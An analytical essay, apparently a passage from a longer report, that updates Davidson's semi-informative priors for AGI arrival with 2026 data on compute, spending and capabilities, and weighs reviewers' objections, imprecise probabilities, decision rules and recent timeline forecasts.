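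The exact share is uncertain because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which would raise the share to 84%. If the record were still xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26, the share would be 74%. Because trials are counted in percentage increases, even a twofold error in the record changes the answer only modestly.

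Spending has also grown faster than assumed. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million for GPT-4, so the largest run now costs roughly $400 million. If the trend reported in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) continues, the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027, nine years earlier than in Davidson's central case. These costs are not strictly comparable with Davidson's, since the same Epoch AI data put GPT-3 at $2.1 million instead of $4.6 million. Computation is also getting cheaper faster than assumed. The assumed 100-fold fall in price over 16 years requires 33% more computation per dollar each year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports 49% a year for AI chips since 2023.

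Research effort is harder to measure, and it may have grown a little more slowly than Davidson assumed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of 8.8% a year. In 2024 the number rose by only 6.3%. If research effort grew by 8.8% a year from 2020 to 2026, there were about 51 trials instead of the 63 implied by Davidson's 11%.

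Counts of people are less consistent. According to a news report by zhangxinyue (2025), the number of AI researchers in China rose from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, which is growth of at least 20% a year. The same report puts the number in the United States at over 63,000, while Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 519,000 workers in AI development. Davidson's model needs only the growth rate, but that rate is meaningful only if the definition of who counts as a researcher stays fixed. These counts also leave out any research done by AI systems.

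Davidson calculated that the combined estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. That calculation used the growth assumptions of 2020, however, and faster growth has two opposite effects. More trials have failed, which lowers the estimated chance of success for each later trial, but if the growth continues, many more trials will take place before 2036.

The computing-power estimate carried over from research effort shows how large each effect is. With the central inputs, the growth up to GPT-3 was worth 193 typical years of failure, and the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra adds 38. These extra failures cut the chance that the next tenfold rise produces AGI only from 2.2% to 2.0%. The forecast for 2036 therefore depends mainly on how far the record still has to rise:

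| Largest training run by the end of 2036 | Further growth from GPT-6 Astra | Typical years still to come | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10^27 operations (Davidson's $1 billion case) | 7-fold | 9 | 9/(299 + 231 + 9) = 1.7% |
| 6.5 × 10^29 operations (Davidson's $100 billion case) | about 700-fold | 31 | 31/(299 + 231 + 31) = 5.5% |
| 9 × 10^33 operations (fivefold growth every year) | about 10 million-fold | 76 | 76/(299 + 231 + 76) = 12.6% |

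In 2020 the same model gave 8.8% with the $1 billion assumption. That assumption makes little sense now. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth since 2020, and at that rate the record would pass the level assumed for 2036 in little more than a year. The last row isn't credible either. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and ten more years of that would raise the cost of a $400 million run to about $110 trillion, close to the world's current annual output.

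The middle row seems the most reasonable of the three. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, and four more years of fivefold growth would bring the record almost to the level in that row, at a cost of about $60 billion. Most of the 5.5% would then fall before the end of 2030. One good reason not to rely on computing power alone is that, if the record stopped rising after that, the model would assign no probability to AGI arriving in later years, even if researchers kept finding better ways to use the same computers.

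## Whether the estimates are too speculative to use

The same 70 years without success can yield anything from about a 0.1% to a 66% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2036, depending on the start date, the unit of effort and the reference class. People who call these estimates too speculative may mean that the inputs are guesses, that no single probability can describe what anyone knows, or that nobody should base decisions on such numbers. These complaints need separate answers. Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report before publication, objected to reducing the answer to one number, though he had no better number to suggest.

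### Guesses as inputs

When a doctor works out how likely a patient is to have cancer after a positive test, the cancer's prevalence and the test's accuracy both come from data. If 1% of such patients have cancer, and a positive result is ten times as likely in those who do, the chance rises to about 9%. A draft forum post, *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, objects that people run the same calculation on guesses. They guess that there is a 1% chance that aliens exist and that reports of UFOs are ten times as likely if they do, and arrive at about 10%. They then acknowledge that the numbers are speculative, but the post argues that this doesn't make the calculation sound.

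Davidson's calculation is open to the same complaint. The first-trial probability rests on loose comparisons, and Davidson weighted the different models by intuition. Davidson also sometimes starts from a view of what final probability would be reasonable, uses it to limit the inputs, and adjusts both until they fit. This method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is a respectable way to make opinions consistent, but it means that the 8% for 2036 partly reflects what Davidson already found plausible.

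A reader also has to search for the choices that matter. In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson says that an ideal mathematics paper makes its assumptions clear at the start, but that in less ideal papers the key assumptions are scattered and readers have to dig for them.

Treating every option as equally likely does not remove the guesswork. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines an estimate of AI catastrophe that multiplies four chances of 50%, one for the failure of each safeguard, which comes to 6.25%. Suppose the last safeguard could take two equally likely forms, one of which cannot work once an earlier safeguard has failed. Its chance of working falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.4%. That is half as much again, although the forecaster has only described one option in more detail. (The paper calls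 the increase roughly a third, which is its share of the new figure.)

Still, some guesses are much harder to defend than others. On the calendar-year model, a forecast of a 0.01% chance by the end of 2036 depends on an unstated assumption that human-level AI would take around 100,000 years, which few people would defend if they saw it written down.

Davidson says that different people using the framework would get different results, and offers an online tool in which they can enter their own inputs. The warning does not make the guesses more accurate, but a critic can use the tool to find which guess causes a disagreement, and it is usually the first-trial probability. The complaint about guessed inputs seems right about small differences, such as between 2.6% and 4%, which should not matter to anyone, but it does not show that 0.01% is as good an answer as 3%.

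### What the academic reviewers objected to

The draft Halpern read gave AGI a 1% to 17% chance of arriving by 2036, with a central estimate of about 7%. He called the draft the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, and thought the central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single number. But he said he would not bet money on the conclusions, and wondered whether Davidson would.

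Some of Halpern's doubts concerned events the model leaves out. A government hostile to AI research might come to power, or a country might attack a rival that seemed to have made a major breakthrough. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in a row, a forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each one. Halpern suspected that Davidson had kept thinking of new factors while working on the report, and that ten clever people would think of more. He wanted the model to allow for factors nobody had thought of.

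Davidson agreed that the report probably omits such factors, and said readers should treat its results as one perspective on when AGI will arrive. Halpern's political examples would delay AGI, but an unforeseen event could also bring it forward, so his point is a better reason to widen the range than to lower the number.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser focused on the precision of Davidson's draft, which ended with a probability of 7.3%. They thought the decimal place was too precise for a vague question, vague inputs and a series of arbitrary choices. They recommended a wider range and said the evidence might not permit any precise probability.

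Hanson worried about the shape of Davidson's distribution, which makes AGI most likely to arrive at the start and less likely in each later year. He argued that if the true distribution is a lump centred on some later date, the two will differ most in the earliest part of the range. He was more comfortable using a simple model to estimate the median date than to estimate the chance of an early arrival, which was Davidson's main use for the model.

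The error could be large even if the median is right. Davidson's central case implies a median wait of 299 years from 1956. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 100 years gives AGI a 0.3% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, about an eighth of the 2.6% in the central case.

Davidson considers a normal distribution unreasonable because a forecaster using it would grow more confident of success each year, even after 500 years of failure. This is a good objection to how the distribution behaves in the distant future, but it has little bearing on estimates for 2036. The better reply to Hanson is that the isolated person has no grounds for concentrating probability in any particular century. Hanson's objection matters for anyone who does have such grounds, because it can change the estimate far more than a misplaced decimal point would.

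### Keeping more than one probability

Halpern's main objection applies even if every input is sensible. He compared a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. By symmetry, each has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, so a single probability does not distinguish between them.

After ten tails in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule gives 1/12 for the unknown coin. Davidson's framework represents this difference in the number of virtual successes, but that information is lost when Davidson averages everything into one figure at the end.

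In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we must always be able to say that one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely. If the answer is sometimes indeterminate, a set of probability distributions can represent the belief, an approach called imprecise probability. One practical method is to choose a distribution in the usual way and, whenever the choice among several seems arbitrary, include them all.

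Each distribution in the set gives a probability for an event, and the lowest and highest of these probabilities are the limits of what the person believes. For example, suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036, and a forecaster's set at the end of 2020 runs from Davidson's low estimate of 1% to the high estimate of 18%. The forecaster will buy the ticket for less than $1 and sell it for more than $18. At prices in between, they have no settled view about whether it is a good deal. Someone whose probability was exactly 8% would buy at $7 and sell at $9.

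Hájek and Strasser stress that this differs from saying that any precise number between 1% and 18% is acceptable. On that more permissive view, one forecaster could reasonably believe 3% and another 15%. On the imprecise view, both have gone beyond the evidence by settling on a single number.

Davidson's preferred first-trial probabilities, with calendar years as trials and one virtual success, would give a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of human-level AI in the ten years from the end of 2026. A forecaster who finds even that choice arbitrary could include every possible first-trial probability. Their range for the first ten years would have been 0% to 100% in 1956, but after 70 years without success, the range for the next ten would be 0% to 12.5%.

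The upper limit is the figure from Gott's rule. Davidson noted the same kind of limit in 2020, when it was 20% for the following 16 years. In this model, 70 years of failure rule out a higher ten-year forecast however easy AGI looked at the start, although using two virtual successes would raise the limit to about 23%. But failure sets no lower limit. That has to come from a judgement that serious research fields usually deserve some chance of success, which a sceptic can decline to make. A range that includes all these possibilities therefore reflects the evidence accurately but gives little help to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

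### An investment that two rules judge differently

Choosing the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, requires a single probability distribution, so a person with a set of distributions needs another rule. Halpern prefers minimising weighted expected regret, a rule he developed with Samantha Leung. Regret is the difference between what an action yields and what the best available action would have yielded. Each distribution in the set has a weight, which changes with the evidence, and the rule picks the action whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. As the evidence singles out one distribution, the rule comes to agree with expected utility.

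Davidson's reply to Halpern works through a small example. Someone must decide whether to invest in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Five probability distributions have equal weight. Four assign probability 1 to AGI being far away, and one assigns probability 1 to it being near. Averaging them gives a 1/5 chance that AGI is near, so investing has an expected utility of 3/5. Not investing always yields 1, so it has the higher expected utility.

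Under the four pessimistic distributions, investing yields 0 and not investing yields 1, so investing carries a regret of 1. Under the fifth, investing yields 3 and not investing yields 1, so not investing carries a regret of 2. The regret rule favours investing because investing has the smaller worst regret. Davidson concludes that the rule may recommend preparing for AGI more readily, because it guards against the worst mistake.

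This depends on one distribution in five giving AGI a 100% chance of arriving soon, and Davidson's estimates are far lower. Suppose the set contains three equally weighted distributions that put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1%, 8% and 18%. The worst expected regret is then 0.99 for investing, under the 1% distribution, and 0.36 for not investing, under the 18% one. With the payoffs in the table, not investing is now the better choice under both rules.

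The two rules disagree only if investing has a larger payoff when AGI is near. A forecaster who gives that a probability of 8% and maximises expected utility would invest if the payoff is more than 12.5. Halpern's regret rule favours investing once the payoff is more than 6.5. It would change the decision for investments in between, but in this example it lowers the required payoff by only about half.

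The regret rule is also awkward because adding an option that nobody would choose can change its decision. Suppose the example with Davidson's five distributions also includes a long-term project that yields 3 if AGI is far away and loses 15 if it is near. The project's worst regret is 18, so the rule rejects it. But investing in safety now has a regret of 3 if AGI is far away, since the project would have yielded 3. Not investing has a regret of 2 either way, so the rule switches to not investing, although nothing about AGI or the two original options has changed.

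Davidson left decision rules out for two reasons. He thought it made sense to start with the simplest standard analysis, and comparing rules would have meant listing possible actions and estimating their value for different arrival dates. Both reasons are fair, but they don't answer Halpern's complaint. Halpern did not find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself, and wanted to know what someone should do with it.

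### Whether policy should rely on such numbers

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. They described three possible reasons to trust a forecast. It can be based on a reference class, such as an insurer's record of past accidents, or on a theory, such as the one astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. A forecaster who has neither may still have a good track record on similar questions.

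Extinction caused by AI fails all three tests. It has never happened, no theory yields its probability, and a good record of predicting elections is poor evidence that someone can predict extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a democratic government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that it cannot do so with a number that reasonable people can reject.

Their argument is about extinction, and it has less force against forecasts of when a technology will arrive. Many technologies have already arrived, so forecasters have some reference classes, even if those are poor. People will also be able to check the forecasts, which they could not do after an extinction. And forecasters can build a track record on nearer questions, such as the length of the software tasks that AI will be able to complete by the end of the year.

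But by these standards, estimates of when AGI will arrive have a weak reference class, no adequate theory and no track record. The growth model behind Davidson's research-effort estimate relates effort to progress but does not specify how much progress AGI requires, so it is not a theory of when AGI will arrive. Skill at predicting software results one year ahead may not extend to predicting them ten years ahead.

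How much the uncertainty matters depends on who is acting on the estimates. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work to guide its own grants. A private funder can pay for research without the public's agreement, but a government that wants to close laboratories needs it. A 2.6% estimate from a rough model seems far too weak to support a ban, but it could help an official decide whether a small team should start drafting emergency plans.

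### What refusing a number leaves in place

Someone who declines to estimate the probability still has to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2036. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 2%. An official who turns it down because the forecasts are too speculative has acted as if the chance were below 2%.

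The refusal implies only a limit on the probability, and the official may have had other reasons for it, such as a fixed budget. Someone who uses imprecise probabilities could also decline, because the range of 0.9% to 5.6% extends both below and above 2%. If the precaution would instead prevent $500 million of damage, a chance of only 0.2% would justify it, and every value in the range is higher than that. A rough range can settle some decisions while leaving others open.

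*Can we always assign, and make sense of, subjective probabilities?* accepts that experts disagree wildly about AGI and that the wording of a question easily sways them. But it asks whether anyone would behave as though AGI were as likely to arrive one minute from now as between two and 300 years from now. Hardly anyone would, so people do know something. This doesn't support any particular estimate, however, because even the least informative prior would assign more probability to a period of nearly 300 years than to a minute.

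Words such as "unlikely" avoid false precision but are too vague for some decisions. Scott Alexander points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a space agency may want to make different plans if the chance of reaching Mars is 5% than if it is 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. This is a good argument for stating a number that someone already holds, but it does not show that the number deserves much trust, which still depends on how it was estimated.

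Comparing a confident view with a rough prior can show when the view needs more support. Seventy years of failure to build human-level AI don't by themselves justify being almost certain that it will arrive by 2036, or that it won't. People who hold either view may have good reasons, but those reasons have to come from something other than the time elapsed. Karnofsky uses this comparison to ask who has the burden of proof.

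### Disagreements about history

Better data might not settle these disputes. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disagreements about AI's future are better understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology than as technical ones. It contrasts "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with sceptics who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely if progress continues and superintelligence proves feasible.

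The camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, over what period we should judge technological predictions, and what course technology follows in the long run. Each disagreement corresponds to one of Davidson's inputs. Doubt about non-biological intelligence corresponds to the initial weight on AGI being impossible, and raising that weight from 10% to 50% lowers the central ten-year forecast from 2.3% to 1.2%. With no weight on impossibility, the forecast is 2.6%. The choice of period corresponds to the start date, and counting every year since 5000 BC equally lowers that 2.6% to 0.14%. The course of technology corresponds to the definition of a trial, and counting research effort raises the 2.6% to 5.0%.

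Expressing the disagreement this way shows which parts matter, but does not resolve it. Someone who gives even odds that machine intelligence is possible can still end up within a factor of about two of Davidson's estimate. The choice of which period of history to count changes the estimate much more.

Grand theories of history have a poor record of prediction. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a law of acceleration, which he extended to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. For reasons like this, they think strong transformationalists bear a heavy burden of argument. Davidson's central estimate does not bear that burden, because it gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and allows that AGI may be impossible.

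Fisher and Severini also want the debate to draw on expertise beyond that of AI researchers and technology companies. Davidson's reviewers included two philosophers and an economist, which was a small step in that direction. Another concern is that belief that AGI is near creates pressure to be the first to build it. A published forecast could then help bring about what it predicts, and none of the probability models includes this risk.

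### Whether funders gave the report too much weight

When the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes in 2022 for essays that might change its views on AI, a forum commenter brought up the three reviews of Davidson's report and judged them all strongly negative. The commenter said that someone who agreed with the reviews would not use the report's reasoning to guide decisions, as Karnofsky had. If such criticism had not already changed funders' minds, the commenter argued, essay writers needed to know why.

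Davidson replied that the passages quoted from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser were about excessive precision and the use of a single probability, not about whether the estimate was too high or low or whether people should worry less about AI. Davidson also pointed to Halpern's praise. Another commenter added that the reviewers had criticised the model without giving different answers.

Halpern accepted the number but had doubts about how people would use it. That is a serious criticism of a report meant to inform grants, but it gives a funder no reason to lower the estimate from 8% to 1%. Under his preferred decision rule, the same doubts can be a reason to do more.

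Other critics thought the report had made funders too relaxed. One commenter complained that funders gave it far too much weight even though its method had completely failed to predict AI that can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. But with a start date of 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the method gives a 67/366, or 18%, chance of AI passing the test by 2023, so a pass by then would be a mild surprise and wouldn't show that the method had completely failed.

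The success is still evidence about the inputs. A first-trial probability of 1/100, the top of Davidson's range, would have given it a 40% chance, while 1/1,000, the bottom, would have given it a 6% chance. But the commenter picked the Turing test after AI had passed it or come close, and a fair comparison would also include goals that AI researchers have not reached.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy had based its funding on badly reasoned beliefs that AGI was probably 30 or more years away and that the risk of ruin was low. His main example was Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors, not Davidson's. He did not think that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 excused the organisation. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers that there is a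 10% chance the ship will sink as early as next week.

One respondent agreed that Open Philanthropy's views around 2020 were roughly as Yudkowsky described, and recalled that Davidson's report implied much later dates than Cotra's. But the respondent doubted that these views much affected grants for technical research. People wanted to fund work that would help if AGI came soon, because they had more influence over that outcome. When most people assumed AGI was far off, Open Philanthropy treated its arrival within two decades as a real possibility and spent money accordingly.

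If this account is right, the difference between an 8% and a 20% chance by 2036 may have changed few grants, because either was high enough to justify the work. Yudkowsky's ship analogy is a fair warning against a different mistake, which is to use a small probability from a method that ignores what AI systems can do to dismiss someone who has looked at those systems and seen signs of danger.

The same discussion covered how far a weak argument should move someone who starts with almost no opinion. The respondent thought that even a wild argument can justify a large change if it has some connection to reality, and added that inaction is also a choice. Another participant disagreed, arguing that bad arguments exist for every possible date, so finding one for a particular year is hardly more likely if that year is correct. Suppose a shaky argument for AGI by 2036 had a 90% chance of appearing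 if AGI was coming by then, and an 80% chance if it was not. Hearing it should raise a 2.6% probability only to 2.9%.

### How to give the method a track record

Waiting until 2036 will reveal little about Davidson's estimates unless AGI arrives by then. Its arrival would favour the 18% estimate over the 1% estimate by 18 to 1. If AGI has not arrived, the 1% estimate will gain by a factor of only 1.2, because that outcome was more likely than not under both estimates.

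A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum announcement, observed that the prior should also work for other technologies in the same reference classes. The reader's examples included mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medical advances that extend life faster than people age. Most of these predictions would take decades to score, but researchers could test the method sooner by applying it to past goals whose outcomes we already know.

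Davidson proposed a list of wild predictions from 1850 to 1920 that would do this, but left the work to others. How researchers selected the goals would matter more than the arithmetic. They would have to take the goals from documents of the time before looking at what happened, without dropping the ones that everyone has since forgotten. They would also need to record when serious work began on each goal and decide in advance what counts as success.

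The test would not have to be very large. Suppose researchers found 40 goals that serious fields had just begun to pursue and followed each for 50 years. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 implies about 13 successes, 1/300 implies about six, and 1/1,000 implies about two. Chance would shift these counts by two or three either way, so 40 cases could clearly distinguish the ends of Davidson's range from each other, but could less reliably distinguish the middle from either end.

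The existing tests cover only parts of the method. Gott's surveys concerned how long things last, not when a new technology appears. The AI Impacts study of mathematical conjectures concerns first successes. With a median of 117 years, the study's constant solution rate predicts that mathematicians will solve 26% of conjectures within 50 years, while the falling rate in Davidson's model predicts 30% with the same median. The difference is too small to matter much. Neither study tests the guess of 1/300, on which the central forecast mostly depends.

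## How far evidence about AI progress should replace the prior

In 2021, Karnofsky used Davidson's estimates to judge how strong the evidence for early arrival has to be. He himself forecast a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, and he defended this forecast mainly by other methods.

### Karnofsky's burden-of-proof argument

His argument has roughly four steps:

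1. A claim needs extraordinary evidence only if some sensible starting point makes it very improbable.
2. The history of effort so far is a sensible starting point for AI.
3. It gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.
4. These figures are not far below his own, so evidence about AI needs to be only moderately strong to close the gap.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be. The last two columns of the table give how many times more likely the evidence must be if human-level AI arrives by a given date than if it does not.

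| Arrival by | Davidson's central estimate (range) | Karnofsky in 2021 | Evidence needed from the central estimate | Evidence needed from the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | 1.3 times | 11 times |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 6.7 times | 32 times |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 times | 38 times |

The argument works if we accept the central estimates. MacAskill put the ratio for a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance at about 3, so two independent results of that kind would close even the largest gap those estimates imply. The low-end estimates require more evidence, but far less than the factor of 10,000 that MacAskill required for the claim that we live at the most influential time in history.

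The second step is more open to dispute, because other starting points give lower numbers. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while AI that automated research might raise growth to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky accepts this as a reason to doubt forecasts for 2036 and earlier. He replies that growth sped up over most of earlier history, and that one projection of this longer trend reaches growth above 30% a year between 2043 and 2065. This supports his forecast for 2060 much more than the one for 2036.

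He is more persuasive about past hype. According to the history he relies on, there was only one period of great optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. A sceptic therefore has less reason to treat today's forecasts as the latest in a long series of failed ones.

The argument also covers only the arrival of AI, so Davidson's priors don't support two further claims that Karnofsky makes. He thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans would stop being the main force in world events soon after AI arrived and, if they did, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

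### Combining a prior with evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not.

The central prior of 2.6% for AGI by the end of 2036 corresponds to odds of 0.026/0.974, or 0.0267. If the evidence is 20 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it does not, the odds rise to 0.534, which is a probability of 0.534/1.534, or 35%.

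| Prior for the end of 2036 | Where it comes from | After evidence 20 times likelier | After evidence 200 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ancient ambitions as the reference class | 2% | 17% |
| 2.6% | Davidson's central case, calendar years | 35% | 84% |
| 5.0% | Davidson's central case, research effort | 51% | 91% |
| 12.5% | Gott's rule | 74% | 97% |

The ratios of 20 and 200 are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is near. A forecaster might reach 20 by judging that some achievement had a 40% chance of happening by now if AGI is less than ten years away, and a 2% chance otherwise. A second achievement of the same kind should count for much less. An AI system that does well on one hard mathematics test will probably do well on another, so multiplying 20 by 20 would count much of the same evidence twice.

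Gott's prior starts with about five times the odds of AGI that Davidson's does, and that ratio stays the same however much evidence both are updated on. Choosing between them therefore matters as much as a fivefold disagreement about the strength of the evidence. The choice stops mattering once both priors lead to the same decision. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI would probably act the same way at 84% as at 97%. Someone insuring against AGI not arriving would care a lot, because the chance of that is 16% under Davidson's prior and 3% under Gott's.

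One difficulty with the example is that "not by 2036" includes arrival in 2040, and the world in 2026 probably looks much the same whether AGI arrives in 2034 or 2040. Suppose the evidence is equally likely for any arrival date up to 2050, and 200 times as likely as it would be if AGI came later or never. The central prior assigns a 2.6% chance to arrival by 2036 and a 3.5% chance to arrival from 2037 to 2050. After the update, the chance of arrival by 2036 is 40% rather than 84%. With Gott's rule as the prior, it is 48%.

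Strong evidence that AGI is decades rather than centuries away brings estimates from the two priors close together, but leaves the exact decade uncertain. Narrowing it down requires evidence about the speed of progress, such as how quickly AI is taking over AI research.

### Why the estimate falls while AI improves

Davidson's prior gives an 8.0% probability of AGI by 2036. If it is updated only on AGI not having arrived by 2025, the probability drops to 4.6%, which is awkward because AI systems had become far more capable by then.

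Most of the drop comes from the shorter time left in the forecast period. The two figures imply that the model gave AGI a 3.6% chance of arriving in the five years up to 2025. Removing those years leaves 4.4 of the original 8 percentage points, which rescale to 4.6% given that AGI did not arrive. If the forecast always looks ten years ahead, the drop almost disappears. In the central calendar-year case, the ten-year chance falls from 2.65% at the end of 2025 to 2.64% at the end of 2026. Any news about AI that is even 1% more likely if AGI is near would outweigh the effect of that year without AGI.

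The isolated person would still have grown slightly more pessimistic while everyone else was watching AI improve. That is the right conclusion from what the person knows, because the thought experiment withholds all evidence of the improvement. Anyone who has seen that evidence should adjust the figure to account for it.

Davidson offered the 4.6% for readers who could already tell in 2020 that AGI was more than five years away. He also listed evidence that should move people away from the prior, including expert surveys, economic trends, estimates of the computing power AGI needs, and the gap between AI systems and people. To illustrate the gap, he named running a company, writing a novel, being a good parent and conducting scientific research.

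### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The gap in scientific research has narrowed a great deal, most of all in mathematics. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one.

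Software has moved almost as fast. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March. The 12-hour estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

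AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

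People remain better at work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, tested this. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is much harder to train one that way to choose research directions, because a choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

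The prior leaves out evidence about what AI systems can and can't do, which can shorten or lengthen a forecast. It would be very surprising for an AI system to solve famous open problems if AGI were several centuries off. But an AI system's poor judgement about what is worth doing suggests that some requirement for AGI is still unmet, and a forecaster who thinks several such requirements remain should expect a longer wait.

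### The newest forecasts beside the priors

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

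A panel of experts expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought that more than half of the panel would agree AGI exists by 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defines AGI as a system that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition is looser than Davidson's on both cost and coverage. Lee contrasts it with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

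At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By their definition, transformative AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and be in use on a large scale.

The next table compares these forecasts with Davidson's central calendar-year prior for the same period. It counts the panel's median date as a 50% chance of arrival by that date.

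| Forecast | Chance of arrival | Prior for the same period | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.3% | 200 to 690 times likelier if it is coming |
| Expert panel, agreement that AGI exists | 50% by 2050 | 6% | 15 times likelier if it is coming |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, nearly all valuable work | 0.4% by 2043, judged in 2023 | 5% | 14 times likelier if it is not coming |

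The panel's forecast requires only weak evidence, and the achievements in mathematics alone might justify it. A forecast of arrival within about a year requires much stronger evidence. Starting from Gott's rule lowers the requirement, but the evidence must still favor arrival that soon by a factor of between 38 and 130. The evidence also has to distinguish arrival in 2027 from arrival in 2030 or 2035, which is much harder than showing that AGI is not a century away.

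The group's own record gives some reason for caution. Its forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved quickly during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median was then January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later he thought the harder milestone of a superhuman researcher was likely in 2027.

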